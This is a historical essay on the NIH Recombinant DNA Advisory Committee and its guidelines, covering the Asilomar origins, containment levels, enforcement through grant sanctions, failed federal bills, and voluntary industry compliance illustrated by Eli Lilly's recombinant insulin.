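# The Decline of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee and Voluntary Compliance by Industry

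## The NIH committee and its guidelines

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) advised the Director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of biomedical research in the United States, on the safety of genetic engineering. NIH set it up in October 1974 as the Recombinant DNA Molecule Program Advisory Committee and later shortened the name. In April 2019, NIH renamed it again and gave it a broader advisory role. The committee drafted the NIH Guidelines, the safety rules for recombinant DNA research that NIH first issued in June 1976, and reviewed some experiments. The Guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, not a law, so a company that took no NIH money could choose whether to follow them.

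### Recombinant DNA and the call for a pause

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources, usually to copy them inside a living cell. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft environmental impact statement, describes the method. An experimenter isolates DNA from two kinds of cell and cuts both with restriction enzymes, bacterial proteins that leave matching ends, so fragments from the two sources can join. One of the two DNAs is the vector, a carrier that the cell will copy, usually a virus or a plasmid (a small piece of DNA that bacteria keep separate from their chromosome). The experimenter then puts the joined molecule into a host cell, which passes it on each time it divides. By 1976 researchers had moved genes from toads and fruit flies into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

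Much of the fear came from the choice of *E. coli* as host, because many strains live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria. A bacterium carrying a toxin gene, or a stretch of DNA from a tumour virus, might leave the laboratory inside a worker and spread. Nobody had seen this happen, and NIH called the hazards speculative. NIH also expected foreign DNA to handicap most hosts. It calculated that an organism making up 90 percent of a population but growing 10 percent more slowly than its natural counterpart would fall to one part in a million in 207 generations, or about eight days at one generation an hour. Antibiotic resistance genes were an exception, because they could help the host survive.

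The first dispute arose in the summer of 1971 over a plan to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can make human cells resemble tumour cells, into a gut bacterium. The scientist who proposed the experiment postponed it after months of discussion, according to *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. In 1973 the members of a research conference on nucleic acids voted to raise the matter with the National Academy of Sciences, and a narrow majority voted to publish their letter in *Science*. The Academy appointed a committee of scientists from the field. In a July 1974 letter, with Paul Berg of Stanford as first signatory, the committee asked researchers worldwide to voluntarily put off certain experiments until the hazards had been better assessed. It also called for an international meeting and asked the NIH Director to appoint an advisory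 committee to oversee research on the risks and write guidelines.

NIH founded the committee on 7 October 1974. Its charter described it as "a technical committee, established to look at a specific problem", and that description remained in the charter through several changes in the committee's work.

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in Pacific Grove, California. Of the 150 people who came, 52 were scientists from abroad, 16 were journalists and four were lawyers. The organisers wanted to keep to scientific questions, but the lawyers pressed ethical ones in one session. The conference concluded that most of the work could go ahead behind barriers matched to the estimated hazard, but that a few experiments should wait. The RAC held its first meeting in San Francisco immediately afterwards and recommended that NIH use the Asilomar conclusions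 until it had more detailed guidelines.

Writing the detail took the rest of the year. The committee's July 1975 draft drew many letters, most complaining that it was too lax and others that it was too strict, and a new subcommittee revised it. In December, at La Jolla, California, the members voted item by item on three versions set out line by line. The chairman, DeWitt Stetten, then telephoned the NIH Director, Donald Fredrickson, to tell him that the country had its rules. As Fredrickson tells it in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Stetten came back to his colleagues with his shoulders drooping and mumbled, "He wants to have a public hearing on them." Fredrickson held the hearing in February 1976 and sent questions back to the RAC, which adopted some of his proposed changes and rejected others. He issued the Guidelines on 23 June 1976.

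### Containment

The Guidelines relied on containment, meaning barriers that keep engineered organisms from spreading, and they combined two sorts of barrier in every permitted experiment. Physical containment concerned the laboratory and ran through four levels:

- P1 meant ordinary good practice on an open bench, in a room the public could enter.
- P2 added limited access during the work, and safety cabinets for procedures likely to throw a lot of fine droplets into the air.
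- P3 required a laboratory apart from public areas, with air flowing inwards and all work in open vessels done in cabinets.
- P4 was a sealed suite with airlocks, showers and gas-tight glove cabinets, of the type that laboratories use for the most dangerous natural pathogens.

Biological containment required researchers to use a host and a vector that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The usual host was *E. coli* K-12, a weakened laboratory strain that does not normally settle in the human bowel. With standard vectors it counted as EK1, the lowest level. For EK2, biologists had to weaken the host or vector further, for instance by making the bacterium sensitive to bile salts, and show in laboratory tests that the inserted DNA would almost never survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required tests in animals, including humans or primates, to show the same result.

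Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had signed the 1973 letter to the Academy, gave an example of how experiments were assigned their levels in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977). A researcher who wanted to copy a bird gene in K-12 could chop up all of the bird's DNA and insert the mixture. This was called a shotgun experiment, and it needed P3 and EK2 because nobody knew what else was in the mixture. If she first purified the fragment she wanted to 99 percent and had evidence that it held no harmful genes, she could drop one step on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or to P3 with EK1. Once she had isolated a single line of cells, characterised it rigorously and shown it to be harmless, P2 and EK1 were enough. The same shotgun experiment with primate DNA needed P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3, because genes or viruses from a close relative seemed more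 likely to act in people. Nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval by January 1977, so that work could be done only in the handful of P4 laboratories.

These assignments were informed guesses, and NIH admitted that the data were limited and that others could have reached different conclusions. When unsure, NIH leaned towards caution. For example, an apparently harmless plasmid carrying the part of SV40 that does not cause cancer needed only minimal containment under the Asilomar recommendations, but P3 or P4 under the Guidelines. The rules covered only recombinant DNA, however. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that no federal body oversaw cell fusion, which also mixes the genes of different species.

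For the time being, NIH banned six kinds of experiment. Researchers could not use DNA from the more dangerous pathogens and tumour viruses, clone genes for potent toxins, or make plant diseases more virulent or wider in range. They could not give microbes a drug resistance they do not acquire naturally if this could compromise a treatment. They could not release an engineered organism into the environment. They also could not grow more than 10 litres of culture containing recombinant DNA known to make a harmful product, unless the RAC made an exception for work of direct benefit to society.

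### From investigator to Director

The scientist who ran a project first estimated its hazard and chose containment levels from the Guidelines. She put both in her grant application, with a certificate that the necessary facilities and training existed. Her institution's biohazard committee, the forerunner of the institutional biosafety committee (IBC), inspected the laboratory and reviewed the project, and it could require stricter safeguards than the Guidelines did. At NIH, the study section, the panel of scientists who judged the grant on its merits, also checked her estimate. If the panel and the investigator could not agree, the question went to the RAC or to the Office of Recombinant DNA Activities, a small administrative unit at NIH. Under the 1976 rules, both the local committee and that office had to review every permitted experiment before it started.

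The full RAC reviewed a minority of projects. It handled disputed classifications, requests to exceed 10 litres, and above all new hosts and vectors at the EK2 and EK3 levels, which no one could use until NIH had certified them. Its meetings were open, and reporters attended them. NIH announced them beforehand in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily gazette. The RAC made recommendations to the Director, who made the decisions.

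The committee therefore had no formal power to stop anything. In practice it had more power from 1976 to 1978, because so much had to wait for its advice. Singer reports that by January 1977 NIH had certified only one weakened strain of K-12, with either of two plasmids, and one modified virus; a researcher whose EK2 experiment needed anything else had to wait. Members could also catch what an applicant had left out. One application did not mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent nerve toxin. A member who knew the species pointed this out, and the application was refused.

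NIH could back its advice by ending a grant, a heavy sanction for a university biologist, but only if somebody discovered the violation. A science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 wrote that among the younger researchers it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". By 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment knew of three violations, none of them a threat to health. It drew no firm conclusion from that number, because the system might have been working well or violations might have gone unreported.

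Scientists had mostly asked for this centralised arrangement. According to Fredrickson, they did not want colleagues on a local committee second-guessing their protocols and were more comfortable with NIH panels in Bethesda, Maryland. They then found that NIH had to approve every change to an ongoing project in advance, and they resented the delays.

### The revision of 1978

NIH said in 1976 that it would revise the Guidelines often, but set no procedure for doing so. Within six months, Fredrickson thought they needed changing, in part because the molecular biologists who wrote them had taken too little advice from experts on infection, who doubted that K-12 could ever cause an epidemic. The RAC began a new draft in January 1977. NIH published it that September and held a hearing in December, but its parent department, the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, then ran its own review,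 with another hearing and 170 letters of comment. The new Guidelines appeared in December 1978 and took effect on 2 January 1979. Fredrickson said the rules had been "practically frozen" for two and a half years while the science advanced.

From then on, NIH had to publish any proposed major change in the *Federal Register* at least 30 days before a RAC meeting, so that the public and other agencies could comment. The RAC, which met quarterly, considered the proposal, and the Director then published a decision, which had to present "no significant risk to health or the environment". The same procedure applied to new hosts, changes of containment level and exceptions from the prohibitions, which NIH could now grant case by case. The committee still only advised, but the Director could no longer take a major step without consulting it. The revision also exempted some experiments and lowered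 containment for most others, beginning a long relaxation of the rules.

The committee's membership grew and broadened in stages. The 1974 charter provided for 12 members, all from molecular biology, virology, genetics and microbiology. An amendment in April 1975 raised the number to 16 and added epidemiology and infectious disease. The first member from outside the sciences joined in January 1976, and a second that August, after NIH issued the Guidelines. In September 1976 the limit rose to 20, with botany and plant pathology among the new fields and four places for other disciplines or the general public.

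The larger change came in December 1978, when Joseph Califano, the Secretary of the NIH's parent department, reconstituted the committee. He had already taken the power to appoint members away from the NIH Director. The RAC now had up to 25 members: at least eight from molecular biology and related fields, at least six from other sciences, and at least six with knowledge of law, public policy, the environment or public and occupational health. Federal agencies sent nonvoting representatives. Ray Thornton, a former congressman, became chairman. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* records that Fredrickson feared lay members would not follow the technical questions, but later changed his mind because they eased the political tension. Califano wanted the committee to advise on policy, including ethics, but most of the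 matters it considered remained technical.

### The funder as overseer

From its first year, the committee faced the objection that NIH existed to promote the research it was now overseeing. In August 1975, 48 biologists signed a petition against the draft guidelines. They argued that the draft fell well below the standards of Asilomar, that some RAC members were doing the research being regulated, and that an agency with a mission to foster biomedical science was badly placed to restrain it. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff, a prominent critic, called the conflict of interest irreconcilable, but he also thought that regulation by NIH encroached on the freedom of science. James Watson and David Baltimore, both Nobel laureates, were among the scientists who disagreed with the critics and wanted NIH to set a common standard.

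NIH argued that guidelines, unlike a statute, could change quickly as evidence came in, and that a law would take years to pass and need new administrative machinery. It added that scientists already accepted the judgement of its expert panels. Fredrickson also put great weight on openness. He held the public hearing of 1976 although no rule required it, and NIH published the record, which ran to about 4,000 pages by 1978. According to Elizabeth Kutter, who sat on the committee at the time, only a few of its early members worked with recombinant DNA. NIH and the department diluted the influence of those who did by adding people who had no stake in speeding the research.

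This last answer was reasonable but late. The charter did not provide for plant experts until three months after the first Guidelines came out, or for occupational health specialists until December 1978. The answer also met only half of the objection, because new members could balance the molecular biologists on the committee but could not change the mission of the agency they advised. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1981 that this institutional conflict remained unsolved, and suggested that another agency, or another part of the department, might be better placed to administer the Guidelines. Fredrickson would very likely have agreed about NIH's role, since he had told the committee in June 1980 that NIH was not a regulator and must avoid becoming one.

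## Why the guidelines did not bind private companies

NIH could enforce the Guidelines without becoming a regulator because it funded the research. When it released them in June 1976, it announced that they applied immediately to its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). It expected other laboratories to adopt them too, but could not make them do so.

If an institution received NIH money for recombinant DNA work, all such work there had to follow the Guidelines, whoever paid for it. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, NIH could respond to a violation by suspending, ending, or adding conditions to its funding, either for the offending project or for every project at the institution. In principle, one biologist's carelessness could lead to the loss of her colleagues' grants, which gave universities good reason to monitor their researchers.

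Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a brief for Congress, records that other federal agencies agreed to adopt the Guidelines and to require compliance from the scientists they funded. Two of them at first claimed some discretion. The Department of Defense reserved the right to depart from the Guidelines for reasons of national security, although it had no recombinant DNA projects at the time. The National Science Foundation approved funding for an experiment with a yeast species that NIH had not certified, claiming that an ambiguous passage in the Guidelines allowed it to certify the yeast itself. NIH rewrote the passage, and by late 1980 the Department of Defense had dropped its exception.

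The Guidelines did not bind a company that took no federal money, and NIH had no grant to withdraw from it. The company did not have to register its experiments, so NIH would not ordinarily know what they were. The Office of Technology Assessment noted in 1981 that NIH could not penalize a company even if someone found it breaking the Guidelines.

### The sanction in use

NIH withheld money from grantees at least twice. In late 1977 it stopped Charles Thomas, a professor of biological chemistry at Harvard Medical School, from spending his grant on recombinant DNA research, though he could still spend it on other work. He had missed the deadline for filing a Memorandum of Understanding and Agreement, which certified to NIH that an experiment complied with the guidelines. *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds* (1977) reported that NIH noticed the missing form only after the Environmental Defense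 Fund asked it to look into his research. In the same autumn, scientists at the University of California admitted breaking the rules in an experiment with the rat insulin gene, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977). NIH accepted misunderstanding as the explanation for the first two violations it learned of.

Martin Cline headed the division of haematology and oncology at the University of California, Los Angeles. In May 1979 he asked the university's committee on human subjects to review an experimental plan for patients with sickle cell disease, and a year later it had still not decided. In July 1980 he treated two women, one in Israel and one in Italy, for thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia. He took cells from each woman's bone marrow and tried to insert a working gene for part of the haemoglobin molecule into those cells.

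*UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982), the Departmental Appeals Board's ruling on Martin Cline's later appeal, describes how he got approval for the work. The Israeli committee had asked both UCLA and NIH whether the experiment fell under the Guidelines, and had approved a proposal that did not involve recombinant genes. In Italy, he had oral approval from the head of one clinical division. He then used recombinant genes in both countries, and told the Israeli doctors by telephone after he got home. He said that recombinant genes were more likely to work and added no risk for the patients, both of whom had consented in writing. After his return, he learned that the UCLA committee had turned down his plan because it wanted more experiments in mice first.

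UCLA asked Cline to step down temporarily as division chief while it investigated, according to The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980). A special NIH committee found in May 1981 that he had broken both the federal rules on human subjects and the Guidelines. He had done the experiments with nonfederal money that UCLA administered, and NIH had supported only their initial phases. The Guidelines still applied because they covered any recombinant DNA research sponsored by an institution with NIH support.

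In January 1982 NIH withheld $162,283, the continuation of Cline's grant for transferring genes into the blood-forming cells of mice. His application had proposed no work on patients and no recombinant DNA, and NIH awarded the grant only after the experiments abroad. NIH also required him, as a condition of his other grants, to get its approval before any new study in people or any recombinant DNA project under the Guidelines. He appealed, mainly arguing that the punishment was too harsh, but the Departmental Appeals Board upheld it in August 1982. The Board's decision shows that he lost one grant and kept the others under conditions, although a later article, *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, says that he lost all his federal research funding.

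The Board observed that NIH's only recourse was to deny funding for related research. NIH could do so even for Cline's actions on another continent, which were mostly funded by other sources.

### Grants and the Constitution

Attaching conditions to grants was also the easy course legally. The government has no constitutional duty to fund science, so it may attach many kinds of conditions to the money, as long as it does not discriminate between recipients without a compelling reason. Congress had already done this in the National Research Act of 1974, which required a review board to examine any study of human subjects funded under the Public Health Service Act.

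Direct regulation of research raised a First Amendment question. No court had decided whether the amendment's protection of free expression extends to experiments. The Supreme Court had recognised that the press has a limited right to gather news, because it cannot publish without doing so, and scientists could argue that they likewise need experiments to exercise their freedom of expression. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the courts would probably apply a balancing test, under which the government would have to prove that it had compelling reasons for a restriction and that no less drastic measure would work. Protecting health or the environment was the most clearly acceptable reason, but a restriction based on speculative hazards would have been open to challenge.

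A law on growing engineered bacteria in factory tanks would very likely have survived a constitutional challenge. Congress may regulate any activity connected with interstate commerce, and the courts ask only whether a law bears a rational relationship to a valid purpose. The Supreme Court had upheld penalties on a farmer for growing more wheat than his allotment, even if he meant to use the wheat himself. The Constitution therefore helps to explain why the rules first applied to grantees, but not why they weren't extended to private companies.

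### Trade secrets

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes a group of objectors at the public hearing, held before NIH issued the Guidelines, who worried that nobody doing research without government sponsorship would have to follow them. On 2 June 1976, three weeks before the Guidelines came out, Fredrickson met some 30 representatives of industry, including pharmaceutical and chemical companies. It became clear that some companies were already doing recombinant DNA research. Their representatives hesitated to commit to following the Guidelines voluntarily, mainly because they worried about proprietary information.

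Companies had reason to worry that if they told NIH which organism they were using, and for what product, their competitors might find out. The RAC met in public, and anyone could request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempted trade secrets, but officials decided what counted as one.

Patents offered one possible way to make companies follow the Guidelines. Soon after the Guidelines came out, Stanford University asked NIH to review its policy on patenting recombinant DNA inventions (NIH, *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support*, 1977). *Letter from Donald S. Fredrickson to Members of the Recombinant Advisory Committee* (Fredrickson, 1976) set out several options. Under one, universities would keep the inventions they made with federal money but would need the government's approval for each licence, and the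 government could make compliance with the Guidelines a condition. Companies that wanted a licence would then have had to comply, but companies that relied on their own inventions would not.

### Four statutes

Soon after NIH issued the Guidelines, Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits wrote to President Ford that the risk was not confined to federally funded research, and urged him to extend the rules to everyone. In October 1976 the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) set up an interagency committee with Fredrickson as chairman. A subcommittee of officials from the regulatory agencies, with their lawyers, then looked for an existing law that gave the government the power it needed, and examined four in detail.

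The Hazardous Materials Transportation Act covered only dangerous goods in transit. The Occupational Safety and Health Act required employers to protect workers from recognised hazards, so it was of little use against hypothetical ones. Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act let the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) make rules to stop the spread of communicable disease, and two environmental groups petitioned him in November 1976 to use it. Others argued that such rules would need evidence of a link between recombinant DNA and human disease, and HEW declined to issue any.

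The Toxic Substances Control Act looked more promising, because manufacturers had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before producing a new chemical substance. Lawyers generally agreed that a DNA molecule was a chemical substance, but were unsure whether a living bacterium containing one was too. On 9 December 1977 the EPA's Administrator, Douglas Costle, told the Senate that if engineered organisms counted as chemical substances, the agency might logically have to include all living things, which Congress had surely not intended. But two weeks later the EPA published rules stating that the definition did not exclude life forms.

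In March 1977 the committee concluded that no existing law, alone or in combination with others, would clearly reach all recombinant DNA research, and that companies could challenge any broad reading in court. It recommended a new statute. Fredrickson explained the main elements that April in *Summary Statement* (1977), his testimony to a Senate subcommittee. HEW would license laboratories and register projects. The law would cover any production or use of recombinant DNA, because the border between research and pilot production was too hard to draw. The committee recommended that registration be "subject to appropriate safeguards to protect proprietary interests". According to Fredrickson's *Problems of Control and Regulation*, Francine Simring of Friends of the Earth called this condition an opening for industry.

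From August 1978, regulations under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act required scientists to notify a national advisory group of their proposed experiments. The British guidelines did not themselves become law, but the duty to notify applied to scientists whether or not they had a grant. The American workplace statute was harder to use in this way because standards issued under it had to address a significant risk.

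### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979. Fredrickson's staff drafted the first, which the National Library of Medicine describes as the most modest. It was a temporary measure meant mainly to override local rules. Others went much further, and some would have stopped the research until its risks had been assessed. The principal bills, Kennedy's S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 7897 in the House, would have let the research continue under regulation. Representative Paul Rogers later replaced H.R. 7897 with H.R. 11192. The principal bills differed over whom to cover, how to enforce the rules, and whether federal law should override state and local law.

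S. 1217 revived worries about trade secrets because it would have required people working with recombinant DNA to apply for licences and give the government information about their work. A memorandum on the bill, *Beliefs not necessarily reflecting whose of DHEW and the Administration*, criticized the administration for leaving the handling of this information to existing law, which several studies had found did not protect it well enough. Holders of university patents were also uneasy. In *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977), Fornell, a patent administrator, wrote that a science-oriented department such as HEW would treat proprietary matters properly, and asked for news of the bills "so that we can do our lobbying bit".

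Local governments had meanwhile started to make their own rules under their general power to protect health and safety. The best-known example was Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its city council held contentious hearings in the summer of 1976 and appointed a citizens' group to study the matter. The group recommended some restrictions beyond those of the Guidelines, and the council made them law on 7 February 1977. A city committee inspected laboratories and reviewed the containment for proposed experiments.

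A local ordinance could cover everyone working in the area, regardless of who funded them. Berkeley, California, expressly required private researchers to follow the Guidelines, and Princeton, Amherst and Emeryville adopted similar measures. The most comprehensive rules were state laws in Maryland and New York. Supporters of local control argued that the people who would suffer from an accident should decide what risk to accept. Opponents answered that cities lacked the expertise, that organisms could spread beyond city limits, and that scientists and companies would face conflicting rules, a prospect that was a strong argument for a single federal law. By 1981, however, the local rules were little enforced and there was little interest in passing more, so companies in most of the country still had no legal duty to follow the Guidelines.

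Neither S. 1217 nor H.R. 11192 reached the floor. The Senate committee reported S. 1217 in July 1977, but that October Senator Robert Byrd had it placed among the subjects "on the table", where it stayed. Two House committees reported H.R. 11192 in the spring of 1978, after momentum for legislation had gone.

The Office of Technology Assessment gave three reasons for the loss of momentum: the wider membership and duties of the RAC, a growing belief among scientists that the risks were smaller than feared, and a lobbying campaign by scientists against the stricter provisions, especially those of S. 1217. The change to the RAC seems the weakest reason, since NIH made it in September 1976, before Congress took up the main bills, and it gave the committee no power over companies. The other two were connected, since the lobbyists circulated reassuring reports, some still in draft, as soon as they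 could get them. *The Biotechnology Revolution and Its Regulatory Evolution* (Hoffmann 1989) places this in a longer pattern, in which regulation grew when people thought the risks were great and shrank as their fears faded. The National Library of Medicine puts more weight on disagreement in Congress, where some members wanted strong penalties and others preferred to trust scientists or leave the matter to local governments.

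Weak authority over industry therefore had its own causes. For two years Congress considered extending the rules to companies, but it let the bills lapse as the danger came to look smaller. The scientists who campaigned against the bills were probably thinking mostly of their own laboratories, many of which already had to follow the Guidelines. Companies gained more, because they were left with no federal rules on the research.

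### The Food and Drug Administration and the EPA

On 1 June 1978 Kennedy, Javits and four other senators wrote to Califano at HEW, saying that legislation would probably not pass. They urged him to deal with the gaps through executive action under existing law, which the interagency committee had found inadequate 15 months earlier.

Califano tried to apply the Guidelines to private companies through product approval. When he issued the revised Guidelines in December 1978, he directed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to prepare a requirement that any firm seeking approval for a product show that it had followed the Guidelines in all the recombinant DNA work behind it. He also asked the EPA to review its powers, and later wrote to the Secretaries of Agriculture and Labor. He believed that if the FDA and the EPA could both act, "virtually all recombinant DNA research in this country" would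 come under the Guidelines.

A drug company cannot sell a drug without the FDA's approval, which gave the agency leverage over drug companies similar to NIH's over universities. But Congress had given the FDA its powers to protect people who use a product. Its manufacturing rules serve the same purpose, and the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the agency could use them to protect workers, neighbours or the environment. A rule tied to product approval would also have missed any experiment that never led to an application. When the FDA announced that it intended to propose such a rule, several commenters questioned its authority to regulate private research.

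Fredrickson and FDA Commissioner Donald Kennedy instead drafted procedures for voluntary compliance, which NIH published for comment in August 1979. The RAC had voted nine to six that May, with six abstentions, to support mandatory compliance for institutions without NIH funds, but Califano went ahead with the voluntary plan. According to the National Library of Medicine's history, the FDA and other agencies compelled private laboratories to follow the Guidelines. The Office of Technology Assessment in 1981 described industry's compliance as voluntary throughout. Its account is more credible, because NIH would hardly have needed voluntary procedures if the agencies had already made the rules compulsory.

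Senator Adlai Stevenson introduced one more bill, S. 2234, on 29 January 1980, the day NIH added the voluntary procedures to the Guidelines. It would have left companies free to ignore the Guidelines and only required anyone working outside them to notify the Secretary of their work in genetic engineering, including planned experiments. Critics objected that scientists cannot predict the course of their research so far ahead, and Congress took no action on the bill.

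## How voluntary compliance by companies worked

The revised Guidelines of December 1978 allowed companies to register projects with NIH voluntarily, but Fredrickson acknowledged soon afterwards that NIH had limited ability to protect proprietary data submitted to the RAC. He then drafted a fuller scheme with Donald Kennedy of the FDA, which included safeguards for trade secrets. The RAC and the federal interagency committee endorsed it, and NIH added it to the Guidelines in January 1980 as Part VI, "Voluntary Compliance".

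Companies had a say in the rules they were to follow. Irving Johnson, vice president of research at the drug company Eli Lilly, recalls in *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology* (1983) that Lilly, other companies and the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association worked on compliance procedures with NIH, the FDA and HEW. Lilly's scientists also testified before both houses of Congress, attended RAC meetings and sent NIH proposed amendments to the Guidelines.

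### Joining the scheme

A company that joined under Part VI followed much the same steps as a university with an NIH grant. It set up an IBC, which reviewed its projects and approved those that met the Guidelines. The committee needed at least five members who together could judge the risks. At least two had to come from outside the company and represent the surrounding community, but the rest could be employees. The Guidelines barred members from reviewing a project in which they had a direct financial interest. That rule probably meant less at a company than at a university, because the employees on the committee worked for the firm that hoped to sell the product.

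*Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), by the NIH official Bernard Talbot, describes what a company could then send to NIH. It could submit the names of its biosafety committee members so that NIH could check that the committee met the requirements, and 51 companies had done so by 1983. It could also register its experiments, ask what a passage in the Guidelines meant, and ask NIH to certify a new host and vector. In November 1980, NIH stopped registering experiments whose containment levels the Guidelines already specified, which were about 97 percent of those permitted. After that, only a company's own committee reviewed its ordinary laboratory work.

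A company could register one project and not another, follow the Guidelines in its laboratories but not in its factory, or stop participating altogether. If NIH refused to certify a host, a company without NIH money could use it anyway, without penalty.

### Protecting trade secrets

Part VI let a company find out, before it applied, whether officials would treat its information as trade secrets. The company sent its records to the Freedom of Information officer at NIH's parent department, who decided informally whether the government would have to release them. If it would, the officer returned the records to the company, which could then decide what to do.

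The notices that NIH published in the *Federal Register* before each RAC meeting could also reveal proprietary information to competitors if they described an organism or a process too fully. When an application involved such information, NIH therefore had to consult the company about the content of the notice. The RAC then discussed the application in a closed session.

The Office of Technology Assessment objected that a company could withhold important information as a trade secret even when the department disagreed that it was one. If a company considered the structure of its plasmid secret and the officer did not, the company could withdraw the description and apply without it. NIH could refuse an application that did not show what the DNA contained, but it had no remedy if the application looked complete without the missing detail, unless a member happened to notice the gap, as one had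 with the nerve toxin.

### The 10-litre limit

Companies needed NIH's approval mainly when they moved towards production. Producing a drug commercially from bacteria required large tanks, called fermenters, and the Guidelines restricted cultures of more than 10 litres. The 1976 version banned these larger cultures for DNA known to make a harmful product. The later version banned them for all recombinant DNA unless it was "rigorously characterized and the absence of harmful sequences established", so an applicant had to satisfy NIH that its DNA was harmless.

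Irving Johnson thought the 10-litre limit had little to do with safety. He said 10 litres was probably the most that an experimental laboratory could conveniently handle with ordinary centrifuges, and that nobody had suggested a larger volume of a safe organism was more dangerous. Few people at Asilomar had experience of industrial fermentation, and few of the scientists there imagined that anyone would soon grow engineered bacteria on a large scale. Companies already contained much larger volumes of potentially harmful material and never considered the limit reasonable.

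Johnson had a stake in the matter because the limit was holding up his company's product, but his explanation of the number is plausible. The limit separated laboratory work from manufacturing without requiring anyone to define either. Volume does matter if an organism turns out to be harmful, because more of it can escape, but it matters much less if there is good evidence that the organism is safe, and applicants had to provide that evidence.

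The RAC began reviewing companies' applications in September 1979, four months before Part VI took effect. At that month's meeting it adopted procedures that required applicants to describe their laboratory practices and containment equipment. From October, NIH approved cultures of up to 750 litres. Some early approvals required the company to let NIH inspect the plant, and NIH observers did so at least once. The products that companies submitted for large-scale review included the hormones somatostatin and human growth hormone, and interferon, a protein that cells make in response to viruses.

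On 11 April 1980 NIH published recommendations for large-scale work. They set containment levels for large volumes. Each institution was to appoint a biological safety officer and, for work that required P3 containment, monitor its workers' health. According to Johnson, the recommendations were not formally part of the Guidelines, but companies used them as a model when they prepared applications.

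A company had to apply for approval again every time it wanted to grow the same organism in a larger volume. The larger volume did not change the DNA or the host, which the RAC had already examined, but it could require different equipment, which the RAC also reviewed at first. Many in industry considered the repeat applications unnecessary and burdensome.

### Insulin, from application to production

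Lilly had made insulin since the 1920s by extracting it from the pancreas glands of pigs and cattle, a by-product of the meat industry. Between 1970 and 1975 the supply of glands in the United States fell sharply, while the number of Americans who used insulin grew by 5 to 6 percent a year. The company feared a shortage and considered transplanting insulin-producing cells and making the hormone by chemical synthesis, among other solutions. It also hired Genentech, a new California company, to work on making human insulin in bacteria.

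Insulin consists of two protein chains, A and B. The City of Hope Medical Center synthesised the genes for them for Genentech, whose scientists inserted the genes into *E. coli* K-12. They purified the chains that the bacteria produced and joined them to make human insulin. The companies announced this success on 6 September 1978, but they had made the insulin only on a laboratory scale.

In June 1979 Lilly made the first application to exceed the 10-litre limit. The RAC recommended approval in September, and a month later the NIH Director gave the company permission to use 150-litre containers. In 1980 Lilly asked to use up to 2,000 litres. Before it applied, members of the RAC and NIH officials visited its plant to see how it could contain the bacteria. Its application included detailed engineering specifications for the equipment and monitoring systems, and the proposed operating procedures.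 NIH approved it that year. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research body, also inspected Lilly's facilities and reported favourably on them.

Lilly then built large-scale production plants in Indianapolis and Liverpool. By early 1983 it was routinely using 10,000-gallon (about 38,000-litre) fermenters.

The RAC had considered the bacteria and how Lilly would contain them, but it was up to the FDA to decide whether the insulin was fit for patients. For the time being, the FDA required a new drug application for any drug made with recombinant DNA, even if it was identical to a natural substance. Lilly ran 12 tests to prove that its product was human insulin. It also had to check whether traces of bacterial protein would provoke an immune reaction, so its scientists grew large batches of the same strain with the insulin code removed, put them through the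 normal purification, and tested what was left. The residue provoked an immune response only when they combined it with a substance that strengthens such responses.

Clinical trials of Lilly's recombinant insulin began in Britain in July 1980, and the company filed its application with the FDA on 14 May 1982. The FDA approved the insulin later that year under the name Humulin. It was the first recombinant DNA drug in the world, according to the agency's historian, Suzanne White Junod (2007).

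The RAC's review does not seem to have delayed the project much. Lilly got its first answer about four months after it applied, and had permission for 150 litres nine months before the first trials. LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the RAC, writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Fredrickson was pleased to have helped prevent delays between the laboratory and the factory. The insulin case supports that view, although Lilly was an unusually good applicant, with decades of experience making the drug and the staff to prepare a long submission.

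### Why companies joined

Companies wanted to avoid a law, and following the Guidelines helped show that they did not need one. The bills of 1977 and 1978 had failed, but Congress could return to the subject, as Senator Stevenson did in January 1980. A company caught ignoring the Guidelines would have given him a strong argument for legislation. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the conduct of a few short-sighted companies had led to federal laws covering whole industries before.

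The risk of lawsuits was another reason to comply. Someone injured by an engineered organism could sue the company for negligence, meaning conduct that creates an unreasonable risk of harm. No court had yet decided what reasonable care meant in genetic engineering, and the Office of Technology Assessment expected judges to look first to the Guidelines. A court would almost certainly have found a company negligent if it had ignored them, although the injured person would still have had to prove that the company's conduct caused the harm. Companies were also liable for the negligence of their scientists and production workers.

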